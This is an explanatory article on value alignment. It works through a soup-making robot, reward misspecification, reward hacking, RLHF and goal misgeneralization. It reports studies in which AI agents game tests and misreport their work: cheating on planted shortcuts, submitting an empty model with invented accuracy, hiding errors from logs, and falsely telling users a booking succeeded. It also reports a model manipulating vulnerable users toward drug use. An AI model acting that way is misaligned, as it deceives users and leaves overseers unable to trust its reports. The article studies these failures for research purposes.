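# Value alignment: matching the objectives of AI systems to those of their users as the systems gain autonomy

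## What value alignment means and the terms it uses

Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue its user's objective. For example, a household robot might be helping a woman cook when she has not said which meal she is making. Tomatoes, bread and spinach are on the counter. The robot should purée the tomatoes if she is making soup but leave them chopped if she is making salad, and puréeing can't be undone. The robot may handle a knife perfectly and still spoil the dinner, because it doesn't know her objective and has to infer it from what she does as they cook.

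Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, built this kitchen in simulation to test how well a robot can do that. They also stated the general problem, which is that the objectives of intelligent systems have to match those of their human users as the systems gain autonomy and capability. An objective here is whatever an agent's choices aim at, and it can be as small as making a particular recipe.

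In a passage of his 2019 book that Gardels reprinted in *Human-Compatible AI*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explains that economists and AI researchers use "value" roughly as a synonym for utility, a measure of how desirable anything is. He wants machines that bring him the right pizza and don't accidentally destroy the human race. Because many readers take "value" to mean moral values, he would rather speak of preferences.

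Matching a system's objectives to a person's means that the system aims to get her what she wants, not that it comes to want the same things for itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that learns from observing someone's mornings that she wants coffee. The robot should not want coffee itself. Its aim should always be to get her what she wants, and it should get better at this as it learns what that is.

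### Where the problem comes from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the danger in 1960, when learning programs could already beat their programmers at checkers. He argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines act faster than people can follow, so human criticism of a machine may come too late to help. One of his examples is a bottle factory run for maximum productivity. Its owner may be bankrupted by unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

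Wiener's general warning is about machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that we lack the information to step in before they finish. If we use such a machine, we need to be sure that the purpose we gave it is the one we really have, and not just something that resembles it. Later papers usually quote a shorter version that leaves out the part about speed. That part matters because it makes the harm depend on both a wrong purpose and nobody being able to interrupt the machine, so the owner of the bottle factory would have lost little if he had checked the warehouse every week.

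In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) criticizes the "standard model" of building AI, in which people define a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. Other fields use the same model, as when control theorists minimize a cost function or economists maximize a utility. It works for chess because the rules define the objective. An objective for driving is harder to specify. Russell and Norvig, in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, note that a car with a strict goal of safety would have to stay in the garage, so somebody has to decide how much risk to accept for each mile of progress and how much braking the passenger will put up with. In a laboratory, engineers can reset the system, correct a mistaken objective and try again, but once the car is on the road, the mistake has consequences before anyone corrects it.

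According to Russell, the standard model rests on a definition of intelligence that suits people but not machines. People act intelligently when their actions serve their own objectives, but a machine that acts just as effectively on a fixed objective may be working against the people who built it. As he wrote in an essay for *Edge*, "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". The objectives that matter are people's, so the machine has to be uncertain about them and treat what people do as evidence of what they are. The standard model remains as a special case for tasks where someone can write down the objective completely.

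In a statement quoted by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Russell also described the target more broadly, comparing the machine's objective with the values of the human race. The 2017 formulation requires only a match with the users' objectives. That is easier to study, but people disagree about whether the user's objective is the right target.

### The terms, with the kitchen as example

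Most of the mathematics in value alignment comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns to choose actions that bring reward.

- An agent is anything that perceives and acts. The cook and the robot are both agents.
- A state is a description of the situation at one moment. In the simulated kitchen the spinach is absent or chopped, the tomatoes are absent, chopped or puréed, and the bread is absent, sliced or toasted, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 states.
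- An action is something an agent can do in a state, such as slicing the bread. Both agents can slice and chop, but only the robot can purée or toast.
- A policy is a rule for choosing an action in whatever situation the agent meets. "If the bread is sliced, toast it" could be one line of the robot's policy.
- A reward function gives a number to each combination of state and actions, for a given objective. Here it can give 1 at the moment the food reaches the condition that the cook's recipe calls for, and 0 otherwise. Researchers write the objective as θ (theta), so soup and salad are two possible values of θ.
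- The discounted return is the sum of all rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. If the discount factor γ (gamma) is 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Soup that is ready in four steps is then worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and soup in six steps about 0.53.
- A belief is a probability distribution over the objectives the user might have, for instance 60% salad and 40% soup.

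The belief changes as the robot watches. Suppose it starts at 60% salad and 40% soup, and the cook's first move is to chop the tomatoes. To learn anything from that, the robot needs a human model: an assumption about how a person with a given objective will act. Let the model be that a cook who wants soup starts with the tomatoes 60% of the time, and that a cook who wants salad, who might just as well start with the spinach, does so 30% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each old probability by the probability of the observed action under that recipe, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

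soup: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

salad: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18

new probability of soup: 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.18) ≈ 0.57

One chopped tomato has shifted the belief from favoring salad to favoring soup. In symbols, the update is b′(θ) ∝ P(a | s, θ) × b(θ), where b is the belief before the action a in state s, b′ is the belief after it, and ∝ means "proportional to".

If the robot is 57% sure that the cook's recipe calls for puréed tomatoes, it should not blend them yet, because there is a 43% chance that doing so would ruin the meal. Both recipes call for toasted bread, however, so once someone has sliced the bread, the robot can toast it and lose nothing while it waits to see what the cook does next. A robot with the fixed objective "make salad" would not need to see the cook's next move to decide which recipe to make.

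The update depends on an accurate model of the human. If this cook always does the tomatoes first out of habit, her action is equally likely under both recipes, so the belief in soup should have stayed at 40%, but the calculation would still raise it to 57%.

### Capability and autonomy

Fisac and colleagues name autonomy and capability together, but a system can have more of one without having more of the other. Capability is how well a system can achieve an objective, whatever the objective is. Autonomy is how much a system decides and does between human checks.

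A chess program that a player uses to analyse her games has great capability but almost no autonomy. It finds better moves than she can, but she decides what to do with them. A thermostat, which Russell counts as an agent, has more autonomy but very little capability. It can switch the heating on and off all winter unsupervised, but it can do nothing else. Capability itself is uneven. Russell contrasts a search engine, which has excellent memory but cannot plan, with a chess program, for which the reverse is true.

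A machine's autonomy depends on how it works with people as much as on the machine itself. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which three simulated robot scouts look for a safe path across an unknown map while a human commander judges their plans. Only the commander knows how much weight the mission gives to saving time, exploring, checking suspicious devices and collecting resources. In each round, every scout may propose one plan, which the commander accepts or rejects. After a rejection, the scout revises its estimate of the commander's weights and acts on it without asking again. The researchers deliberately set this limit because scouts that could keep proposing plans until the commander agreed would in effect be under remote control. Removing the limit would take away most of the scouts' autonomy without changing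 their capability.

A machine's speed also affects its autonomy. Wiener pointed out that a car may hit the wall before the driver has reacted to what he sees. By the definition above, a fast enough machine has considerable autonomy even when someone is watching it, because so much happens between moments of effective control.

### What it can mean for objectives to match

In the most literal sense, value alignment means that the machine has the same reward function as the user. Yuan and colleagues use a version of this definition, treating alignment as the distance between the commander's true weights for the four goals and the scouts' estimate of them. They can compute this distance in their game because they assign the commander's weights themselves. Outside a laboratory, nobody has a list of the user's true weights. The user also doesn't need the two reward functions to be identical. If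 the robot's function gives 10 for finished soup and the cook's gives 1, both still lead to the same choices between policies. An exact match is even harder for a machine that learns by watching because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, many different reward functions generally fit the same observed behaviour.

A looser definition requires only that the cook and the robot rank behaviours the same way. Both would prefer soup in four steps to soup in six, and either soup to salad. The 10 and the 1 no longer matter. But a full ranking is far too long for anyone to check. If the robot has six actions (three kinds of cutting, puréeing, toasting and waiting) and a policy picks one of them in each of the 18 states, there are about 100 trillion policies to rank, including those with moves that make no sense. Comparing rankings also treats all disagreements between reward functions alike, even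 though a disagreement over which dinner is best matters to the cook and one over the order of a thousand terrible dinners does not.

The remaining possibility is to look at what the user loses. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) contains an exact definition of this kind. Write V(s) for the value of a policy in state s, meaning the discounted return that it brings on average from that state onwards, scored by the human's reward function. A robot's policy is ε-aligned (epsilon-aligned) in a given environment if, in every state s,

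V_best(s) − V_robot(s) ≤ ε

where V_best is the value of the best possible policy and ε is the loss that one is willing to tolerate. Exact alignment is the case ε = 0. Suppose the best policy would have soup ready in four steps, for a value of 0.66, and the robot dithers and needs six, for 0.53. The loss is about 0.12, which passes if ε is 0.15 and fails if ε is 0.1. A robot that makes salad brings the cook nothing and loses the whole 0.66.

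How well aligned a robot appears to be can depend on the measure used. In a simulated navigation task by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a teacher steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then acted alone on the reward function it had inferred. They drew 500 sets of reward parameters at random and scored the outcome in three ways: the distance between the true and inferred rewards, the difference between the behaviours that the two reward functions make likely, and regret, which is the return the robot loses by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one. The scores showed relatively little correlation (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.47, where scores that rise and fall together come close to 1). They used regret as their primary measure, and it is the closest of the three to what a user would object to.

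Loss to the user is also the quantity that an outsider can measure, because measuring it doesn't require looking inside the robot. It applies even to a robot with no explicit reward function, such as one that copies human demonstrations. The observer needs to know what the robot did and how the user scores it, such as whether the result was soup and how late it came. Experimenters who assign the objective, as Yuan and colleagues did, know the scoring exactly. In a real home, they would have to rely on the cook's judgments and estimate how well the best possible helper would have done.

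The definition must hold in every state, and no tester can visit them all in a realistic setting. *Value Alignment Verification* therefore looks for the smallest set of questions that can determine whether a robot is aligned. A badly chosen test can miss a complete mismatch. For example, a robot's reward function might count only toasted bread. When the tomatoes are already puréed and only the sliced bread still needs toasting, the robot toasts it, the soup is ready, and the measured loss is zero. But there is no soup when the tomatoes still need puréeing, which the cook cannot do herself.

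## How a machine's objective comes to differ from its user's

Several things could have led the robot to count only toasted bread. The cook may have asked it for toast and not mentioned the rest of the soup. Its designers may have scored dinners with a toast detector, because toast is easier to detect than soup. The cook may have praised the robot whenever dinner appeared to be under way, and toast on the counter gave that appearance. Or the designers may have rewarded finished soup, but trained the robot only in kitchens where someone had already puréed the tomatoes, so toasting the bread was always enough to earn the reward. A more carefully worded objective would help in the first case but not in the last, where the reward was already correct.

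### An objective that leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete objective does harm. In their model, the user's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all rise together, and each has a minimum value. The robot receives a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.

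If this process settles, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes, and score higher.

Suppose a household robot has 10 hours a day to divide between cooking (x) and cleaning (y), and its user's utility is ln x + ln y, so each extra hour of either task adds less than the one before. At first the robot cooks for two hours and cleans for eight. The user wants better dinners, so she gives it a proxy objective that counts only x.

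| Hours of cooking (x) | Hours of cleaning (y) | User's utility (ln x + ln y) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Up to five hours of cooking, the robot does what she needed, because the dinners improve by more than the house suffers. After that, each extra hour it moves to cooking harms the house more than it improves the dinners. By nine hours she is worse off than before she asked. The proxy rises throughout the table, so if she looked only at the proxy she would see nothing wrong.

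Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions for this kind of harm. The first is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level form a compact set (one that is closed and bounded). Loosely, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. The second is that some attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough minimum, where how low depends on the proxy and the level of utility. When both conditions hold, optimizing the proxy must eventually leave the user below that level. The first condition is also necessary. Without it, a robot can push some incomplete proxy as far as it will go while the user's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

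In the household example, requiring the robot to clean for at least two hours would stop it at x = 8, where the user's utility is 2.77, the same as at the start. With a one-hour minimum, her utility would fall to 2.20, and with no minimum, her loss would have no limit. If her utility were x + y instead, the first condition would fail. An hour of cooking would always make up for an hour of cleaning, so her utility would stay at 10 and the proxy would do no harm.

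Diminishing returns are common, so the first condition probably holds for most things people want. The unlimited loss is harder to take literally, because it comes from the logarithm and a real house can only get so dirty. In real cases, harm still begins once the robot can push a neglected attribute past the point where the exchange is worth it to the user.

The same pattern appears in the paper's example of a recommender system, whose designers care about four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers put two of the four into the proxy. Their utility, which is the sum of all four, rose at first and then fell, eventually ending below its starting level whichever two they chose.

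One fix is to build a robot that leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any gain on the proxy is then a gain for the user, but the robot has to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. The other fix is to let the user revise the proxy as she goes. For example, she could ask for more cooking until x reaches 5 and then stop the robot. Revising the proxy is sure to help her only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the house slowly enough for her to react.

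### Why users leave things out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the user can't list everything she cares about. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) adds that what she leaves out depends on what she thinks the robot can do, which she often gets wrong.

In one example, a user asks a robot for a cup of tea. She expects it to fetch a ladder, climb up and take the good tea leaves from the cupboard, so she doesn't specify the quality. But the robot can't climb ladders, and its quickest plan is to use the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard.

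A goal here is a set of facts that must be true when the robot has finished. The stated goal is misaligned with the true goal if the robot could achieve everything in the stated goal without achieving everything in the true one. Whether the two are misaligned depends on the robot and its surroundings as well as on the user's words. For example, "make tea" would be an adequate instruction in a kitchen with only good leaves.

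Asking the user whether she has left anything out doesn't help much, because she won't think to mention what she takes for granted, such as that tea must contain water. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest asking her for a plan instead. The robot works out what outcome she expects from the plan, given her mistaken beliefs about the robot, and then looks for another way to reach that outcome. Her true goal must be among the facts she expects to hold at the end. Those include the good leaves, but also a ladder by the cupboard, so the robot still has to ask which ones matter. Her instructions serve as evidence about her goal, but the robot needs a model of her beliefs about the robot to interpret them correctly.

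### A proxy that can be gamed

Some proxies fail even though the designers knew what they wanted. In one racing game, designers rewarded a boat for collecting power-ups, and it learned to spin in circles collecting them instead of following the track. An incomplete proxy would still be safe if raising its score could never make things worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when such proxies exist.

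Write J_proxy(π) for the return that a policy π brings on average according to the proxy, and J_true(π) for its return according to the user's true reward function. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy objective is unhackable if a robot can never raise its score by switching to a policy that makes the user worse off. A switch that leaves the score unchanged doesn't count, so an unhackable proxy may ignore some of the differences that the user cares about.

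"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" illustrates hackable and unhackable proxies with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the user. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the user would rather have the two rooms clean. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because no set of rooms with a higher score is worth less to the user than a set with a lower one. A proxy can also be hackable because it ignores finer differences in value. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3 and the proxy counts each as 1, the attic and bedroom together outscore the kitchen, even though the kitchen is worth more to the user than the two combined.

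The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom was unhackable when the robot either cleaned a room or didn't, but it becomes hackable once the robot can act partly at random. For example, one policy always cleans the attic and nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days in ten. The first scores 1 under the proxy and the second 0.9. But if each room is worth 1 to the user, the first policy is worth 1 to her and the second 1.9, so the policy with the higher proxy score is worse for her.

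A proxy reward is unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy's score while lowering the true one. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward function does or give every policy the same score. This is because a policy's return is a linear function of how often the robot takes each action in each state. Unless two linear functions rise in exactly the same direction, one rises while the other falls in some direction, and a robot that can adjust its probabilities can always take a small step that way. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness. Useful unhackable proxies are certain to exist only when the robot has a finite list of policies to choose from.

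An unhackable proxy can still serve the user badly. For example, a robot with the attic-and-bedroom proxy has no reason to clean the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if no robot would ever find them. They wrote in 2022 that, with some care, developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice.

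*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a looser definition, by Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), that is closer to what a user would complain about. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the robot's present behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The household robot that cooks too much would fail this comparison if it had to clean for at least one hour, but pass if the minimum were two hours.

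### How often current models game their tasks

The theorem shows that almost any proxy can be gamed, but not how often AI systems will do it. Current models often do, at least when the opportunity is close at hand. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI agents difficult tasks in ten categories and left a way to cheat within reach. In one task, the agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, and is prompted to get the highest score it can. The image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. The agent counts as cheating if it tries to read or use that file, but not if it only notices the metadata.

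Averaged over the ten categories, the cheating score ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47%. Scores also varied widely between categories. Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6 Astra cheated on the software engineering tasks, but Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of the mathematics episodes, and GPT-6 Astra cheated every time on tedious calculations such as factoring large numbers.

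Misunderstanding what the user wanted, as the robot with the tea leaves did, doesn't explain every case. In a protein design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submitted designs because using them would misrepresent its abilities, but it opened the file in its next action.

The percentages depend heavily on the set-up. Telling an agent "Don't cheat!" or asking for its own work could reduce cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after being asked for its own work. Muse Spark 1.3's average cheating rate across nine of the ten categories rose from 41.6% to 96.6% when the researchers replaced its developer's harness, the software that gives a model its tools, with a general-purpose one. A low score means only that an agent passed up the opportunities to cheat that Phan and colleagues planted.

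*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested an older generation of models, up to Claude Opus 4.5, and found exploit rates of only 0% to 13.9%. Much of the gap between the two studies comes from differences in their tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is in both, exploited 4.6% of Thaman's tasks but cheated on 52.6% of the creative writing tasks in CheatBench.

Thaman's results suggest that reinforcement learning may make a model more likely to exploit flaws in its tasks. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and the same initial training on text, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 exploited 0.6% of the tasks and R1-Zero 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other details, so the comparison can't prove that reinforcement learning was the cause. In one run, R1-Zero was asked to train and evaluate a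 predictive model. It read the script that would check its work, saw that the script never loaded the model, and handed in an empty model file with invented accuracy figures.

Thaman then made the environments harder to exploit, for instance by moving grading files out of reach and checking each step. These simple changes cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks the models completed hardly changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). But the changes work by removing opportunities, so we can infer little from the result about what the same models would do with a loophole that nobody had noticed.

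More training on a faulty reward doesn't necessarily help. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes text versions of small grid worlds in which the agent sees one reward while the experimenters keep a hidden score for safety. Leading models did well on the visible reward and badly on the hidden score in several of them. Reinforcement learning on smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, didn't correct this. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before they came across the safe one.

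### Approval in place of benefit

Many tasks have no score that a computer can check, so developers use people's judgments instead. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simple form of RLHF that has four steps.

1. The AI system produces two examples of behaviour, such as two attempts at a task.
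2. A human evaluator picks the one she prefers.
3. After many such choices, the developers fit a reward model, which assigns each behaviour a return G that predicts the choices.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the system so that its behaviour earns a high return from the reward model.

The third step needs a human model. The usual one is that the evaluator is noisily rational, meaning that she picks the better behaviour more often but not always:

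P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

The coefficient β (beta) sets how reliably she picks the better of two behaviours. With β = 1, she picks it about 73% of the time when their returns differ by 1. The developers therefore infer a difference of 1 when she prefers one behaviour 73% of the time. If she sees everything the system did and makes enough comparisons, her choices determine every return up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

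In practice the user often sees only part of what happened. Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log, and that can add a command to keep error messages out of the log. Suppose that a failed installation is worth −5 to the user, a failed installation with the error hidden is worth −6, and no attempt is worth 0. When she sees no message, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. She therefore values the empty log at 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6. When she sees an error message, she knows that the outcome is −5. By the formula above, with β = 1, she will prefer the empty log about 99% of the time, and the reward model will learn that hiding a failure is better than showing it. She would favor the error message only if she were more than 83% sure that an empty log meant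 a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Compared with a reference policy, the system makes the evaluator overestimate its results by more, and it looks better to her. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. In the opposite fault, overjustification, the system serves the user less well to keep her from underestimating it. For example, a user may dislike long logs but suspect a silent assistant of skipping the work, so the assistant learns to print everything.

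They proved that RLHF can go wrong in only these two ways in their model, provided that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. If the policy that RLHF rates best is not the best for the user, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly optimal policy that RLHF rates lower.

A more accurate model of the human evaluator can help. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. When the researchers gave the learning algorithm the evaluator's beliefs and what she could see, it found the best policy in three of the four, although they attributed one of those successes to luck. They could specify her beliefs exactly because she was simulated, which nobody can yet do for a real person.

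In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model learns such behaviour. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.

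The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the first model did more to steer users away from booking, which is harder to catch.

In another setting, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Only 2% of them gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. The model learned to recognize those users from what they had told it about themselves, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else sensible advice. With so few of these users, its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change. A developer who looked only at average ratings and standard tests would have thought the model was improving.

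The use of simulated users is a serious limitation, because another language model decided what they would approve of. But Williams and colleagues cite a study with real evaluators (Wen et al., 2024) in which RLHF led models to mislead people about factual and coding questions. Paid raters are also harder to target, because the model usually has no information about them.

Phan and colleagues measured a milder form of the same tendency in current models. They asked each model for the probability of an uncertain event, with and without a sign of what the user believed or had invested in. A model that raises its estimate from 60% to 64% when the user expects the event to happen has moved 4 of the 40 points between 60% and 100%, so it scores 10. The nine models scored between 9 and 35. The test doesn't show whether training on approval caused the shift.

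### The right reward and the wrong objective

Even when the reward is exactly right, the system may learn to pursue something else that happened to coincide with the reward during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

The standard demonstration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gives a reward, so the reward function describes the task perfectly. But in the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it could miss the coin and run to the end of the level.

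The coin is at the right-hand end of every training level, so an agent that goes for the coin earns the same reward as one that goes for the right-hand end. Training on this reward can't separate the two goals, and the agent's goal depends on which is easier to learn. Tests on more levels of the same kind wouldn't show which goal it had learned.

The agent missed the coin less often when the experimenters placed it at random in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), reports a method in which the agent learned to go for the coin by continuing to train on the new levels without reward.

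The experimenters could make these repairs because they already knew to separate the coin from the wall. The soup robot's designers would have to realize that every training kitchen had puréed tomatoes, and that this mattered, before they thought of leaving some whole.

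## Why more autonomy makes a mismatch more dangerous

A cook standing next to the soup robot will notice that it has left the tomatoes whole and can tell it to purée them. If the robot works alone in an empty house, she comes home to toast instead of soup. Its objective is equally wrong in both cases, but in the second it does more before anyone notices. The case against autonomy begins with this delay, but it also depends on how machines plan, what they have access to, how well they search for high scores and what they need to reach a goal. The evidence for some parts of this argument is much stronger than for others.

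### Fewer checks for each decision

Suppose each of a robot's decisions has a 1% chance of going against its user's wishes. If the user checks after every decision, there is a 1% chance that the robot has acted against her wishes since her last check. If she checks after every 10 decisions, the chance is 9.6%, and after every 100 it is 63.4%. The formula is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of decisions between checks. A faster robot has the same effect as a less attentive user, because it makes more decisions between checks.

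The formula assumes that errors are independent, as they might be if the robot occasionally misheard an instruction. Errors caused by a wrong objective are not independent. If one robot in 100 leaves the factory with the wrong objective and gets every decision wrong, while the rest get everything right, the chance that a given user suffers at least one bad act is 1%, however many decisions her robot makes. The average is still one bad act per 100 decisions, but all the bad acts fall on one household in 100.

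Checking helps that household more than it would if the robot's errors were random slips. Once the user sees what the robot is doing, she can stop it and avoid all the later errors, whereas catching one random slip doesn't prevent the next.

Most real mismatches lie between these two cases. The soup robot always goes wrong when the tomatoes are whole, and only then. If someone usually purées them in advance, the user could check for weeks without seeing a problem. A check also has to show her what happened. If she checks only the log, an assistant that leaves errors out of it would pass.

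### Longer plans

A robot that works for longer between checks can carry out longer plans, in which an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. If it wrongly decides at the start that the cook wants salad, it will wash the lettuce, mix a dressing and leave the blender in the cupboard, all of which make sense given that decision.

We can include this in the calculation by assuming that each step still has a 1% chance of error, but that after one mistake every later step is wrong too. Over 100 steps, an average of 37 would then be wrong, compared with one if errors were independent. If the user checks the robot after every 10 steps and corrects any mistake, the average falls to about 5. Real robots recover from some of their mistakes, so 37 is pessimistic.

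Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hot Mess of AI* that random variation usually builds up over a series of actions unless something actively corrects it, and that many real-world actions are irreversible. A robot that takes lettuce out of the fridge by mistake can put it back, but it can't restore a tomato it has puréed.

### More ways to affect the world

The harm a mistake can do depends on what the system can change. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as before. Even if it acts at random, it is unlikely to cause a disaster, because it would need considerable skill to write a change that passes review. An agent with permission to install its own changes wouldn't need to pass review,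 so the danger depends on its access as well as its skill.

Extra actions also give the robot more policies to choose from. In the simulated kitchen, a seventh action, such as ordering groceries, would multiply the robot's 100 trillion policies by 16. The new action can't lower the best score the robot can reach on its own objective, because the robot can ignore it. But ordering groceries could raise the robot's score while leaving the user worse off.

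### Robots that choose their own goals

Some robots choose which goals to pursue as well as how to reach them. An open-ended learning robot explores whatever is new or surprising, or practises whatever it is getting better at, so that it has useful skills by the time someone gives it a task. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues warn in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024) that such a robot might search a personal bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room. The user might not have given it any instructions, so poorly worded instructions need not be the cause.

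Their Purpose Framework is a way to direct this exploration. A purpose is what the user or designer wants, such as having fruit sorted into different containers. A desire is the robot's internal version of a purpose. The desire applies anywhere, and in each place the robot has to work out a specific goal that satisfies it, such as apples in a pot and pears on a plate. The designer can build in a desire, such as keeping the battery charged, or the robot can learn one from its user. A desire is aligned with a purpose if both correspond to the same states of the world wherever the robot works.

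Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate the framework with an imagined robot that visits people by day and by night. It has two built-in desires: to be with a smiling person, which is worth 1, and to be at the charger, which is worth more the emptier its battery is. As it explores, it finds that people smile at it during the day but are asleep at night.

The user wants the robot to visit people during the day, so she adds a purpose worth 1 each time it does. It still visits them at night because nothing discourages this. She then adds a reward of up to 1 for recharging at night and a penalty of 10 for visiting anyone at night. If the robot visits a sleeping person and recharges on the same night, it scores −10 + 1 = −9 on the purposes she has given it.

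The penalty has to be large enough to deter the robot. If the only way to the charger went past someone's bed and the penalty were 0.5, the trip would still score +0.5, even without counting the value of a fuller battery. Nothing yet discourages the robot from recharging during the day either, when she wants it to visit people. Baldassarre and colleagues note that she might later have to add a purpose for that too.

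The user corrects the robot after watching what it does. If she had gone away for a month after giving it the first purpose, it could have kept visiting people while they slept. The framework lets a designer rank safety above every other desire, but somebody still has to work out what safety includes. It also doesn't explain how a robot should learn a purpose accurately.

### Stronger search

A flaw in a proxy does no harm until the robot finds a policy that exploits it, so a more capable robot should find more of these flaws. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulated environments:

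- In the traffic simulation, the agent drives some of the cars, among others that behave like human drivers.
- In the COVID simulation, it tightens or relaxes social distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas.
- In the glucose simulation, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes.
- In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river.

They wrote nine faulty proxies for these environments, trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also varied how long the agents trained, how finely the agents could control a car's acceleration and how much infection testing the COVID agent could use.

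For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five it fell abruptly, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. In one case, designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged onto the highway, slightly slowing the cars already there, while agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged.

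Stopping scores better because the other cars don't have to slow down. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If all 20 drive at 90 km/h so that it can merge, the average speed is 90. If it stays on the ramp while the others drive at 100, the average is 95, but its passengers never reach their destination. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have thought the proxy worked.

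Some of the other cases may or may not count as failures, depending on what the user wants. In the COVID simulation, agents with larger networks tightened the rules earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also included the political damage from restricting people before they could see a reason for it. In the glucose simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues assumed the patient's true objective was to keep costs low. At their prices of $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, avoiding one visit saves only enough to buy about 4,200 units. A patient who could afford the insulin might still prefer the larger network.

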